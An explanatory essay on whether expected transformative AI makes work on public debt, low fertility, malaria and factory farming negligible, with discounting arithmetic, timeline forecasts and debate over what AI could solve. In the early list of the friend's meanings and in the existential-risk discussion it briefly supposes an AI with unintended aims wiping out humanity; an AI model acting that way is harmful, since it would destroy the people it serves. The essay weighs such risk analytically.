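# Do ordinary social problems still matter if transformative AI is coming?

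## What does it mean to say that AI makes other problems negligible?

Some people who expect very powerful artificial intelligence within a few decades argue that falling birth rates, public debt, poverty and similar problems hardly deserve effort now. Others reply that these problems still matter, partly because they may affect how the arrival of that AI goes. Public debt is a useful example because official forecasts for it extend decades ahead. The US Congressional Budget Office expects federal debt held by the public to grow from about 99% of GDP in 2025 to 175% in 2056, or $168 trillion, according to *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO's Long-Term Outlook*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget. Someone who reads those figures might worry about the taxes her children will pay in 2060, while a friend who follows AI tells her not to bother because the world will be unrecognisable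 by then.

The friend could mean at least four different things, and an answer to one may not answer the others. We need a few terms to tell them apart.

### The basic terms

An ordinary problem, here, is a social, demographic or economic problem that would exist without advanced AI: low fertility, debt, disease, war.

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), set out the idea in 2016 in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*. He meant it to be broader than "artificial general intelligence", roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and "superintelligence", AI that far surpasses people. AI that automated most medical and engineering research might qualify even if it could not run a kindergarten, but an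 assistant that saves office workers an hour a day would not. It is easy to set the bar too low. Muehlhauser reported in 2019, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. The industrial revolution moved most workers in rich countries off the land and multiplied incomes many times over, so an AI boom that added a percentage point to annual growth for a decade would fall well short.

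The transition is the period in which transformative AI arrives and takes effect. Funders use the word in much the same way. For example, Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025) announced that its AI programme would be called "Navigating Transformative AI" and described the aim as helping humanity through that transition. A good outcome is a long-term future after the transition that is far better than the alternatives, such as one in which people are free, healthy and safe for many centuries. People disagree about how sharply good and bad outcomes divide.

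An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved. Examples would be an engineered pandemic that killed everyone and a worldwide dictatorship that could never fall. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would not be one if civilisation recovered.

Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible results, each multiplied by its probability. If an action has a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives and otherwise saves none, its expected value is 100 lives.

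Cause prioritisation means comparing whole problem areas to decide where more money or effort would do the most good. For example, a foundation might ask whether its next $10 million should go to malaria or to AI safety.

### Undercutting and outweighing

Back to the friend. When he says that the debt of 2060 won't matter, he may mean any of these:

- AI will solve the problem. It will make the economy grow so fast that the government can repay the debt without pain.
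- AI will kill everyone first. If an AI with aims its makers never intended wipes out humanity in 2045, nobody will owe or collect anything in 2060.
- AI will change everything, so planning is pointless. Money, taxes and perhaps states will work so differently that no budget plan from today will fit.
- AI is simply more important. The debt may hurt exactly as much as the forecasters expect, but effort spent on the transition does more good.

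If AI solves the debt, kills the debtors or disrupts the plans, it undercuts work on the debt today, which loses some or all of the value it would have had. If AI is merely more important, that work keeps its value but work on AI is worth more. The Worldview Investigation Team at Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares charitable causes, made this distinction in *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* (2025) and examined only the claims that AI undercuts other work.

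Judging whether AI undercuts a project takes different evidence from judging whether AI work outweighs it. The first depends on when the project's benefits will arrive and what AI is likely to have done by then, and requires no comparison with other projects. The second requires estimating how much good the next dollar would do for the project and for AI work, and the estimate for AI work is usually harder to make.

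Mosquito nets show why refuting one of the two claims doesn't refute the other. A commenter on the Rethink Priorities piece pointed out that a treated bednet lasts only about three years. A donor should therefore worry about AI undercutting her gift only if she expects AI to end malaria, end humanity or upend aid work within about that time. Suppose she doesn't, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that her gift buys nets that will prevent two deaths. She has refuted the undercutting claim. But if an AI safety researcher tells her that the same gift to his field would prevent ten deaths in expectation, she would have to dispute his estimate, because the lifespan of nets has no bearing on it.

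The reverse is also possible. If nobody can find a safety project that does any good, his estimate collapses and AI work no longer outweighs work on other problems. But a pension reform whose benefits would come in 2060 may still be a waste of effort, since AI could overturn the pension system whether or not safety grants achieve anything.

People do talk past each other here. Another commenter told the Rethink Priorities team that their case was basically irrelevant, because the main reason to favour AI work had always been that AI matters more. The team answered that they had deliberately picked a narrower question, and that they doubted AI work always matters more. They also mentioned that AI can raise the value of other work, a possibility the friend's four meanings leave out. For example, restricting the sale of ingredients for biological weapons does modest good while few people know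 how to make such weapons, but it does much more if AI spreads that knowledge.

Undercutting also comes in degrees. A project with a 30% chance of becoming pointless keeps roughly 70% of its expected value. Someone who argues from undercutting alone that other problems are negligible therefore needs to be nearly certain that AI will make work on them pointless. Otherwise, they also need to claim that AI matters more.

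### The small-shift argument

The main reply that this reference follows accepts that an enormous amount depends on AI, but holds that an ordinary problem can slightly change the probability that the transition goes well. Because so much depends on that outcome, even a slight change can matter more than the problem's direct harm.

The person worried about 2060 could therefore give her friend a second reason to care about the debt. Besides affecting tax bills afterwards, it might leave the government short of money during the transition and cause it to handle the transition badly. Whether this is true of debt is an open question. Karnofsky's *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)* offers a case where the mechanism is easier to see. A society with strong protections for animals might keep them through an explosion of technology, while a society without such protections might remain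 indifferent to animals. Karnofsky is much less confident about building new welfare programmes now for an age of mass unemployment, because it is hard to design policies that will reliably help as the world changes so much.

### Where the argument came from

The negligibility argument is older than current AI systems. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, which forecast a "singularity", a point at which technological change becomes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. That October, in *Kurzweilomics*, the economist Arnold Kling considered how this would affect common worries about the middle of the century: America's external debt, the cost of Social Security and Medicare, and global warming. Using his own growth forecast rather than Kurzweil's, Kling (2005) wrote that these problems "will be trivialized by the sheer heights that economic wealth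 will have scaled" and that the mountain of debt "will seem like a molehill by 2040".

Kling borrowed Kurzweil's idea that the rate of innovation doubles every decade, and assumed that productivity growth would double with it. Growth of 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005 would become 7% in the next decade and 14% in the one after. Ten years at 7% roughly doubles output per person, and ten more at 14% multiplies it by about 3.7, so output per person in 2025 would be more than seven times its 2005 level. An average income of $35,000 would pass $250,000. Kling thought a fivefold rise would be enough to make the debt trivial. But he described himself as sceptical about artificial intelligence, and said he was still not comfortable watching the government pile up obligations.

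The predicted fivefold rise did not happen. According to figures in *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, real output per person rose from about $44,000 to about $70,000, a factor of 1.6. The forecast was wrong, but that does not refute the reasoning, which was conditional. If output had grown fivefold while the debt stayed the same, the debt would have fallen to a fifth of its previous size relative to output.

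When Kling repeated the passage on his blog at Econlib (2005), one reader replied that government had shown it could grow as fast as the economy, so the fiscal problem might not look any smaller. Another doubted that anyone in 2025 would accept a pension that bought a 1990 standard of living. This seems a better objection than the absence of the growth Kurzweil predicted, because it would apply even if that growth arrived tomorrow, since voters in a richer country expect more from the state. FAI adds that AI may deliver much of its benefit as free or very cheap services, which make people better off without producing much for a treasury to tax.

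Scott Aaronson, a theorist of computation, was an early critic of Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he wrote that people in his field learn to approach a question as large as how to build human-level AI by looking for an easier question that probably needs an answer first. In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander dismissed worries about underpopulation with the line "2100 is not a real year" in *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*.

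An undated question on LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed AI, applies the argument to politics. *Why do futurists care about the culture war?* asks why people such as Elon Musk and Peter Thiel fight over issues that the singularity should eliminate. On this view, illegal immigration will end because everyone will be able to join a society of their own and nobody will need to move to a richer country. Gun violence will no longer be frightening once people can keep backup copies of themselves. The distribution of wealth will matter less because the equivalent of food stamps will buy a better life than a million-dollar salary does today.

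Nearly all of these are claims that AI solves the problem, and they leave out that food stamps of that kind help only if someone with power over the wealth decides to issue them. Even if the technology existed, people could keep fighting over who gets it, perhaps more bitterly than before. The question in the title also has a fairly simple answer, which is a small-shift argument. A futurist might fight over today's politics because the winners will be in office, and will set the rules, when the AI arrives.

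By 2025 the idea was affecting decisions about money and careers. Rethink Priorities reported hearing it often at a conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Some who voiced it worked on other causes and had begun to doubt their own projects, and potential funders had doubts too.

Musk has made this argument himself. He said on a podcast in January 2026 that people should not worry about saving for a retirement 10 or 20 years away because "It won't matter" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). He takes a slightly different position on the national debt, calling AI and robotics "pretty much the only thing" that will solve the crisis (Pringle, 2026, *Elon Musk says AI is the only way to fix the debt*). Someone who believes that can still consider the debt a grave problem, because AI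 might not solve it.

The closest current counterpart to Kling's essay is *The AI Bubble and Government Debt* (2026) by the economist Dean Baker, which reaches a similar conclusion while assuming far less growth. If AI raises annual productivity growth by one percentage point, US output in 2036 would be $42.8 trillion instead of $38.8 trillion. Running deficits of $2 trillion a year until then, instead of $1 trillion, would cost an extra $350 to $400 billion in annual interest. Baker argues that this is not much to worry about when income is $4 trillion higher.

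This is a sound enough reason for calm, but a weaker reason to leave the deficit alone. The distinction between undercutting and outweighing helps show why. Baker compares the cost of the debt with the size of the AI boom, but nobody has to choose between them. The boom doesn't depend on the deficit, and cutting the deficit would still save up to $400 billion a year. That saving would lose some of its value in a richer country, which would feel the loss less, but not most of it.

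Two months later another economist, Justin Wolfers (2026), estimated in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* that the debt would be sustainable if the economy grew by about 6% a year. He says that economists who are excited about AI have in mind a rise from 2% to 3%. Some technologists talk of 10% a year for a decade, or even 50%. Only the technologists' numbers look anything like transformative AI, so the friend who calls 2060 unrecognisable is siding with them against most economists. Wolfers allows that the technologists could be right, but he would still bet against an average of 6% over the next decade, partly because new technologies can take decades to raise productivity. Personal computers took about twenty years to produce general gains, and the industrial revolution took sixty.

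## How much does a short time horizon shrink the value of work on ordinary problems?

AI can reduce a project's value only by making its later benefits worthless, so the loss depends on how soon the benefits arrive and how soon the transition comes. Personal computers and the industrial revolution spread slowly, which suggests a long wait, but some forecasters expect the transition in only a year or two. With a rough yearly probability of the transition, we can estimate how much of a project's value remains.

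### The arithmetic

Suppose the transition has the same chance, h, of arriving each year, and a project's benefits count only if they come before it. A benefit due in one year then has a 1 − h chance of coming in time, and one due in t years has a (1 − h)^t chance. If the risk is spread evenly through each year, the chance becomes e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. Economists discount future money with the same formula, so h works like an extra interest rate.

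Most projects pay off over several years, so we need to average that fraction over those years. For a benefit spread evenly from year a to year b, the average is (e^(−ha) − e^(−hb)) / (h(b − a)).

Suppose a bednet protects people from today until it wears out in 3 years. Suppose also that a policy that raises the birth rate adds nothing to the economy until the extra children start work in year 20, then adds the same amount each year until year 60. The table shows how much of its value each keeps under a short time horizon.

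| | h = 0.10 | h = 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Even odds of a transition within | 7 years | 35 years |
| Bednet, years 0 to 3 | 86% | 97% |
| Birth-rate policy, years 20 to 60 | 3% | 46% |

The choice of h hardly affects the value of the bednet, but it changes the value of the birth-rate policy about fourteenfold. Much also depends on the assumption that the benefits end completely at the transition, which this calculation takes as given. If the policy kept a fifth of its usefulness after the transition, it would keep 23% of its overall value at the higher rate instead of 3%.

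### Alexander on underpopulation

Low fertility is a good test case because its harms build up over generations. In *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, Alexander gave nine reasons not to worry much about it, and only the last depends mainly on a coming technological upheaval.

He started with the projections available in 2022. In these, world population would rise until a little after 2100, mostly because of births in sub-Saharan Africa, and would take centuries to fall below its present level. By 2100, the United States would grow from 330 million people to 430 million and Britain from 60 million to 80 million, largely through immigration, while Germany would shrink from 80 million to 70 million. India would peak at 1.8 billion in 2060 and end the century at 1.6 billion, still above its current 1.3 billion. Japan and China would shrink most, Japan from 125 million to 70 million and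 China from 1.4 billion to 800 million. East Asia would still have about 50% more people than in 1920, when its numbers terrified Westerners.

Alexander concedes that fewer workers would have to support more pensioners, and he expects people to retire later as a result. But he finds it odd to fear both this shortage of workers and mass unemployment from automation, and says you have to choose. He is right about any single future, but a government that doesn't know which future it will get might sensibly prepare for both.

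He also accepts the disputed argument that average intelligence should drift down if educated people have higher genetic intelligence on average and fewer children. He cites an estimate from Iceland of a decline of about 0.3 IQ points a decade, which would put the American average at 97.5 by 2100. Environmental improvements might offset the decline, and he doesn't expect it to be catastrophic.

He guesses that science would slow about tenfold per century if the number of researchers stopped growing, because the easy discoveries run out. A 30% fall in population would then lower the pace of discovery in 2100 from 10% of today's pace to 7%. He finds it hard to worry about such a small difference, though he admits this may be a flaw in him.

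He says his real argument is that 2100 "is not a real year", and he compares worrying about underpopulation then to worrying about underpopulation on Mars. He expects a singularity before 2100, probably from AI and otherwise from genetic engineering for intelligence. He puts the chance that neither brings one by then at 5-10% and won't spend much thought on that possibility.

Alexander's numbers support a weaker conclusion than that. Counting from 2022, a 5-10% chance of reaching 2100 without a singularity implies a constant risk of 3-4% a year. At that rate, a birth-rate policy begun in 2022 would have kept between a quarter and a third of its value. A benefit that arrived only in 2100 would have kept 5-10%, which is still a lot if the problem is big enough. The discount makes underpopulation several times less important, but the remainder is small because the projected harm is mild, so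 Alexander still needs his first eight points.

### Sumner's event horizon

In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, the economist Scott Sumner reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He thinks AI may create an event horizon, a point beyond which nobody can forecast any social trend. He considers three scenarios: AI progress slows sharply, robots with human-level intelligence take over almost all jobs, or superintelligence moves the world in a direction he can't imagine.

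Even in the middle scenario, he can't tell what would happen to fertility. Everyone might live like a billionaire, except for scarce things such as oceanfront homes. People might have so many amusements that they would have even fewer children. Or technology might make parenthood cheap and pleasant, and large families might give meaning to lives without work.

This is a claim about what we don't know, so it doesn't justify setting benefits after the transition to zero, as the formula does. Someone who can't tell whether extra births will be worth more or less than expected has no reason yet to count them as worth nothing.

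Sumner applies the same idea to public debt. He thinks the current fiscal regime looks unsustainable by the usual measures, but very fast growth could change that. He still says governments should not plan their finances around such growth, which he compares to winning the lottery. He admits that this advice fits awkwardly with expert opinion. Many AI experts put the odds of such growth close to 100% and some of the rest predict extinction, so neither group has much reason to worry about the debt.

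He leans towards thinking superintelligence may not be possible soon, but his advice doesn't depend on that. A government that saves before a boom gives up some spending it could soon have afforded many times over, but one that borrows against a boom that never comes may face a debt crisis. If the crisis would cost twenty times as much as the saving (an invented ratio), saving is the better bet whenever the chance of no boom is above 5%.

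### The case for worrying about depopulation

The demographic outlook has worsened since Alexander wrote. In *How much does global population decline matter?* (Greenberg, 2025), the economic demographer Dean Spears told Spencer Greenberg the case he and Michael Geruso make in *After the Spike*. The world's birth rate was 2.3 children for every two adults. The United Nations expected it to reach 2 in 2064 and population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. If the rate then settled at the current American level of 1.6, the world might have about 2 billion people 300 years later. Spears adds that lifetime birth rates have fallen below 1.9 in 26 countries and have not returned to 2 in any of them.

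Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, expects the decline to start much sooner. He told Derek Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, that world fertility probably fell below the replacement rate in 2023 and that population will start to shrink around 2055. He thinks the UN has been slow to abandon its old worry about a population bomb. The UN's forecast for South Korea is some evidence for his view. It predicted 350,000 births there for 2023, and the real figure was 230,000.

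Spears and Geruso care more about progress than about pensions. Many people can use the same idea without depleting it, so everyone gains from living among more people who might have ideas. More people also help to cover fixed costs. For example, when Spears's mother had a rare cancer, the family had to drive to a larger city to find a specialist. Their case is broader than the one Alexander answered with his 10% and 7% figures, because a shrinking population would lose specialists and services as well as researchers.

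The two sides disagree about whether the decline would correct itself. Alexander observed that the Amish have about seven children per family and double in number every twenty years. If that continued, there would be 450 million of them in America by 2250, slightly more than the 430 million people outside high-fertility religious groups. Spears replied that this requires the children in every generation to stay in the group and keep having large families. Quebec's Catholics once had very large families too, and Geruso, who descends from them, has one brother and one child. Greenberg answered that a single group with a strong enough culture would suffice, and Spears agreed that he couldn't rule that out.

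Spears doubts that even an ideal artificial womb would bring the birth rate back to 2, because raising a child takes years after the birth. Fernández-Villaverde, who says that fertility and deep learning are the only two important things right now, thinks adjusting to a smaller population will be much easier if AI and robots produce enough growth to pay for pensions. But he doesn't see how AI could replace the village pub where neighbours meet, or keep hospitals open in a country with too few people to fill them. His extreme example is Thailand, which would fall from 63 million people to about 2 million if its fertility stayed at 0.8 for 200 years without immigration.

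The discount shrinks the value of preventing distant harms much more than near ones. Even at 2% a year, a benefit 200 years away keeps less than 2% of its value, and one 300 years away keeps about a quarter of 1%. Thailand's emptying therefore matters mainly to people who think the AI transition may never come. But other harms are already here. Philadelphia is closing primary schools for lack of children, and Fernández-Villaverde links the tax burden of Spain's pensions to young conservatives' preference for a radical party. Work on these problems would still be valuable if transformative AI arrived in 2040. If the population peaks earlier, the later harms also arrive sooner and are discounted less.

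The birth-rate policy in the illustration has another weakness, unrelated to AI. Spears says cash payments mostly change when people have children and have little effect on how many they have. Sumner notes that China's birth rate rose after the one-child policy began in 1980 and didn't return to its 1980 level until 1993. If governments can barely change birth rates, the policy may have little value to lose if transformative AI arrives.

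### When forecasters expect the transition

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gave the shortest timeline of any prominent forecast. It predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. A superhuman AI researcher here means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecast gave a 35-65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Its main evidence was an estimate by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

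Alexander's own timeline is a little longer. In his Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* (2026), he gave a 25% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He also gave a 50% chance that AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields would follow within four years.

The philosopher Toby Ord told Rob Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038, though he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) argues that people should plan for dates across several decades, because even those who expect AI soon usually give much later dates a sizeable chance.

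The latest dates come from a large panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May, the median expert put the chance of artificial general intelligence before 2100 at 80%. If it came, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, gave 2047.

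Recent experience counts against the late dates for transformative AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. In December 2024, the median researcher in a survey of over 1,000 expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a maths problem of the calibre of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. But Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. AI would need to have effects of that kind before it could make a pension reform or a birth-rate policy pointless.

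Forecasts also move fast in both directions. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how expected dates moved closer in early 2025 and then further away than before. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). A thirty-year project can't change course every quarter, so its funders need an estimate that allows for such swings.

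### Reasons for scepticism

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He denies there is good evidence that AI will then improve itself ever faster over a long period until it far surpasses us, as many people expect. In one model he criticises, from Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

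Thorstad replies that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving only because companies put more people and money into the research. He adds that growth runs into bottlenecks and physical limits. As a caution against extrapolating from past growth, he cites a 1960 model that was fitted to past population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

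The speed-up METR estimated is some of the evidence he asks for, because it suggests that AI is now contributing to its own improvement. But a doubling of speed is far from showing that the process can continue through a thousandfold gain. His argument therefore still counts against Alexander's confidence in a singularity. It is weaker against transformative AI, which doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

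In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, from Into AI Safety, Thorstad also argues for working on poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism now instead of on speculative futures.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more doubtful that the change will be sudden than that it will be large. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, groups AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though both transformed society. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts that a break such as AI improving itself could overturn this picture, but says that even then no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, the formula's sudden cut-off is wrong, and a project would lose its relevance gradually over the years after the AI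 arrived. A ten-year lag would raise the share of its value that the birth-rate policy keeps from 3% to 9% at the higher rate, and from 46% to 56% at the lower.

### What a late transition is worth

A slow project gets most of its remaining value from futures in which the transition comes late, even if they are unlikely. Suppose a funder thinks there is an 80% chance that the yearly probability of the transition is 10%, and a 20% chance that it is 2%. The birth-rate policy then keeps 12% of its value, nearly four times what it would keep if she were certain of the 10% rate. More than three quarters of that 12% comes from the case in which the rate is 2%.

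The next table shows the same calculation for the forecasts. I assume that the policy starts in 2026, pays off from 2046 to 2086, and becomes worthless on the forecast date. The forecasters define their milestones differently and leave gaps, which I have filled with the assumptions shown.

| Forecast | Assumption about the gaps | Value kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alexander, 2026 | Remaining chance halves every 11 years after 2045 | 9% |
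| Ord, median 2038 | Same yearly chance throughout | 12% |
| Ord, median 2038 | 2% a year after 2038 | 29% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Chance rises evenly between the stated dates | 43% |

The two rows for Ord have the same median, but the policy keeps more than twice as much of its value in the second. A median date alone is therefore a poor guide to the value of a slow project. The same is true of the shortest forecast, from Lifland and colleagues, whose range goes up to a 65% chance before 2028. At that figure, the policy keeps about 16% of its value if the remaining 35% goes to futures with a yearly chance of 2%, but only about 1% if it goes to futures with a yearly chance of 10%.

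The discount still matters. To match a project that pays off at once, a project that keeps only 12% of its value has to be more than eight times as good before the discount. Many slow projects would fail that test and some would pass, so comparisons between projects should account for the size of the discount.

### Putting timelines into cost-effectiveness models

Tristan Cook divides the options for funders of global health and animal welfare into fast interventions, such as pain relief, which help only while the money is being spent, and slow ones, such as better schooling and animal welfare laws, which go on helping for years. Most of the interventions that now look most cost-effective are slow. If funders knew that AI would end the later benefits of slow interventions in a year, they should switch entirely to fast ones. Since they don't know, Cook suggests shifting some money to fast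 interventions at the margin, and perhaps preparing to spend quickly if a clear warning comes.

Cook's model treats the benefits of past slow projects as a stock that loses value over time. It multiplies each year's benefits by the probability that transformative AI has not yet arrived, and finds the spending plan with the highest total. It also accounts for diminishing returns, interest on unspent money and a possible one-year warning of AI's arrival. In one run, AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2061. When Cook moves those dates to 2030 and 2040, the best plan spends more on fast interventions. He offers the model as an illustration and warns that its results are sensitive to the inputs.

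In Cook's example, the best fast intervention does five times as much good in its first year as the best slow one, but only a quarter as much in the long run. In a simplified version, the fast intervention does 5 units of good at once, while the slow one starts at 1 unit a year and fades by 5% a year, for a total of 20. If there is a yearly chance h that AI ends the benefits, the slow total becomes 1 / (0.05 + h). At h = 0.10 that is 6.7 units, still more than the fast intervention's 5. The fast intervention does more good only when h is above 0.15, which means better-than-even odds that the transition comes within five years.

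## Would advanced AI actually solve these problems?

The calculations so far assume that an ordinary project loses most or all of its value when transformative AI arrives. The most hopeful reason to assume this is that AI will solve the problem the project addresses. But inventing a remedy is only part of solving a problem. Someone also has to produce the remedy, approve it, pay for it and persuade people to use it.

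### The optimistic case

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives the fullest version of the hopeful argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it could do in its first five to ten years.

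Amodei is boldest about biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. He thinks the main limit on these discoveries is a shortage of talented researchers, because the same few people make them repeatedly and many could have been made years earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. If AI did the whole job of a biologist, including designing experiments and directing the people or robots who run them, Amodei would expect at least ten times as many such discoveries. Biology would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. The results he lists include prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, 95% fewer deaths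 from cancer and a human lifespan of 150 years.

Amodei thinks intelligence has limits. Cells take time to grow, some data don't exist yet, and people have laws and habits that an AI ought to respect. He is therefore very sceptical that we could get a century of progress in a year. He is less worried about clinical trials, which he thinks are slow mostly because the average drug barely works and only a huge study can detect its effect. Regulators approved the first COVID vaccines in nine months.

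Economic growth would follow, partly because healthier people get more done. Amodei also suggests that AI advisers could help poor countries repeat the success of the East Asian economies that grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century. If better technology added another 10 percentage points, the developing world would grow by 20% a year, which he calls a "dream scenario". Income per head in sub-Saharan Africa is about $2,000, and ten years of 20% growth would raise it to about $12,400. Families and governments could then pay for many remedies they can't afford today.

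Cheap research leads to remedies and to the growth that pays for them. Amodei is less confident about growth and inequality than about inventions, and he sees no strong reason to think AI will favour peace or democracy.

*AI and the Transition Paradox*, by Aksel Braanen Sterri, doubts that the wealth from advanced AI would pay for what people need. Sterri thinks workers had to fight for schools, health care and social insurance, and won largely because they could stop production by going on strike. He contrasts this with a view he attributes to Steven Pinker, that richer countries spend more on these things because their voters want them. The threat of a strike weakens as AI replaces more workers, just when people most need new institutions. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since they can't strike and elected governments still pay them. But they got their pensions when employers still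 needed workers, and it is less clear that people nobody needs to employ could win something new.

### Three versions of the argument

The friend who dismissed worries about the debt of 2060 might have meant that AI would solve the problem, kill everyone or make planning pointless. Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigation Team replied to all three arguments.

The team gave three replies to the hopeful version. The first was that even if aligned AI, meaning AI that does what people want, solves our problems in five years, it is worth saving lives until then. The second was to ask how AI would solve these problems, since many have resisted human intelligence for reasons that more intelligence may not remove. The third was that the argument applies to AI safety too, since an AI that will solve everything will also solve that. This last reply seems the weakest, because a safety researcher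 can say that AI will help only if the first very powerful systems are already safe, so safety work can't wait for AI the way malaria research can.

The team responded to the fear that AI will kill everyone by noting that a nuclear war could also make most of our work pointless, yet nobody suggests abandoning everything except preventing one. It cited Ord's estimates, since slightly revised, of a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century and a 1 in 1,000 chance from nuclear weapons. The AI risk is much larger, but a 10% chance of catastrophe still leaves other work with about 90% of its value. In some terrible futures, people or animals would survive and suffer, and work against dictatorship or factory farming might matter more if those futures are likely.

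The argument for saving our money and waiting, because AI may upset today's plans, is more convincing for a pension reform aimed at 2060 than for a measles vaccination given this year. The team noted that waiting always brings more information, with or without AI. Some knowledge, such as whether chickens can suffer, should also remain useful after AI changes other things. A field that stops work loses its experts, so there may be nobody to restart it. Today's AI policies could also become obsolete as easily as anything else.

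### A test of what AI can solve

The team also proposed a rough test. Someone using it lists the things that have to go right for a project to succeed, which may be technical, economic, political or cultural, then asks whether AI is good at each of them and whether it will also help the project's opponents. AI alone is less likely to be enough when many separate things have to go right. The team trusts AI most with innovation, thinks it will probably also reduce costs, and is much less sure about culture and politics.

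HIV treatment shows how politics can keep a technical solution from reaching the people who need it. Scientists have invented highly effective drugs, but political changes in the United States have removed much of the money and infrastructure that got them to patients. One estimate is that this kind of political failure will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030.

As an illustration, suppose a remedy must be invented, produced, permitted and adopted, and each step independently has a 50% chance of success. The chance that all four succeed is about 6%. If AI makes invention certain, the chance rises to 12.5%. If AI makes production certain too, it rises to only 25%, because permission and adoption can each still fail. In reality the steps affect one another, since a cheap and very effective remedy is easier to approve and sell.

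### Malaria

Malaria looks like one of the easier problems for AI to help solve. AI could help design a vaccine that works after one dose, or a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through wild mosquitoes and could wipe them out. Drug companies already know how to make vaccines in bulk, and a gene drive needs only enough altered mosquitoes to start it. The Worldview Investigation Team also notes that no industry would use AI to protect the disease.

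The two remedies face different obstacles. A vaccine has to reach millions of families, who have to accept it. A gene drive avoids this, which is part of its appeal for Amodei, but governments have to agree to release it, and mosquitoes cross borders. Amodei observes that people usually adopt health technologies when each person can choose, while the technologies that stall, such as nuclear power, tend to need a collective political decision, as a gene drive does.

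Dario Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year. If that number fell steadily by half over ten years, about 4.5 million people would still die during that time, so bednets would keep saving lives for years after powerful AI arrived.

### Factory farming

AI might find a way to grow meat from cells at a fraction of the cost of raising animals. The Worldview Investigation Team first argued that building enough factories would take years. A commenter replied that AI could also design faster ways to build them, that investors would have plenty of money, and that many factories could be built at once, perhaps within a couple of years. The team conceded that production was a weak part of its case.

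Lawmakers could still block the sale of cultured meat, and many people have been reluctant to try it. Meat companies can also use AI. If it makes factory farms cheaper to run, cultured meat may have no price advantage, and farms might confine more animals than they do now. Aligned AI would not necessarily prevent this, since most people buy factory-farmed meat and an AI that follows their preferences might help them get more of it.

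But the team accepts that people's attitudes might change quite fast if the alternatives became far cheaper than meat. Someone who wants to end factory farming therefore has reason both to hope for AI and to work now on the laws and attitudes that will determine which side gains more from it.

### Public debt

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the country can grow its way out of public debt, according to *Can AI Help the U.S. 'Grow' Its Way Out of Debt?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates how much AI might help. It starts from the official forecast that debt will reach 175% of GDP in 30 years and adds faster growth in productivity, meaning the output the economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital.

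| Who gets the extra income | Extra productivity growth per year | Extra GDP after 30 years | Reduction in debt, as a share of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone, in proportion to income | 0.5 points | 16% | 39 points |
| Workers and owners in the richest fifth | 0.5 points | 16% | 49 points |
| Only owners of capital in the richest fifth | 1 point | 35% | 49 points |
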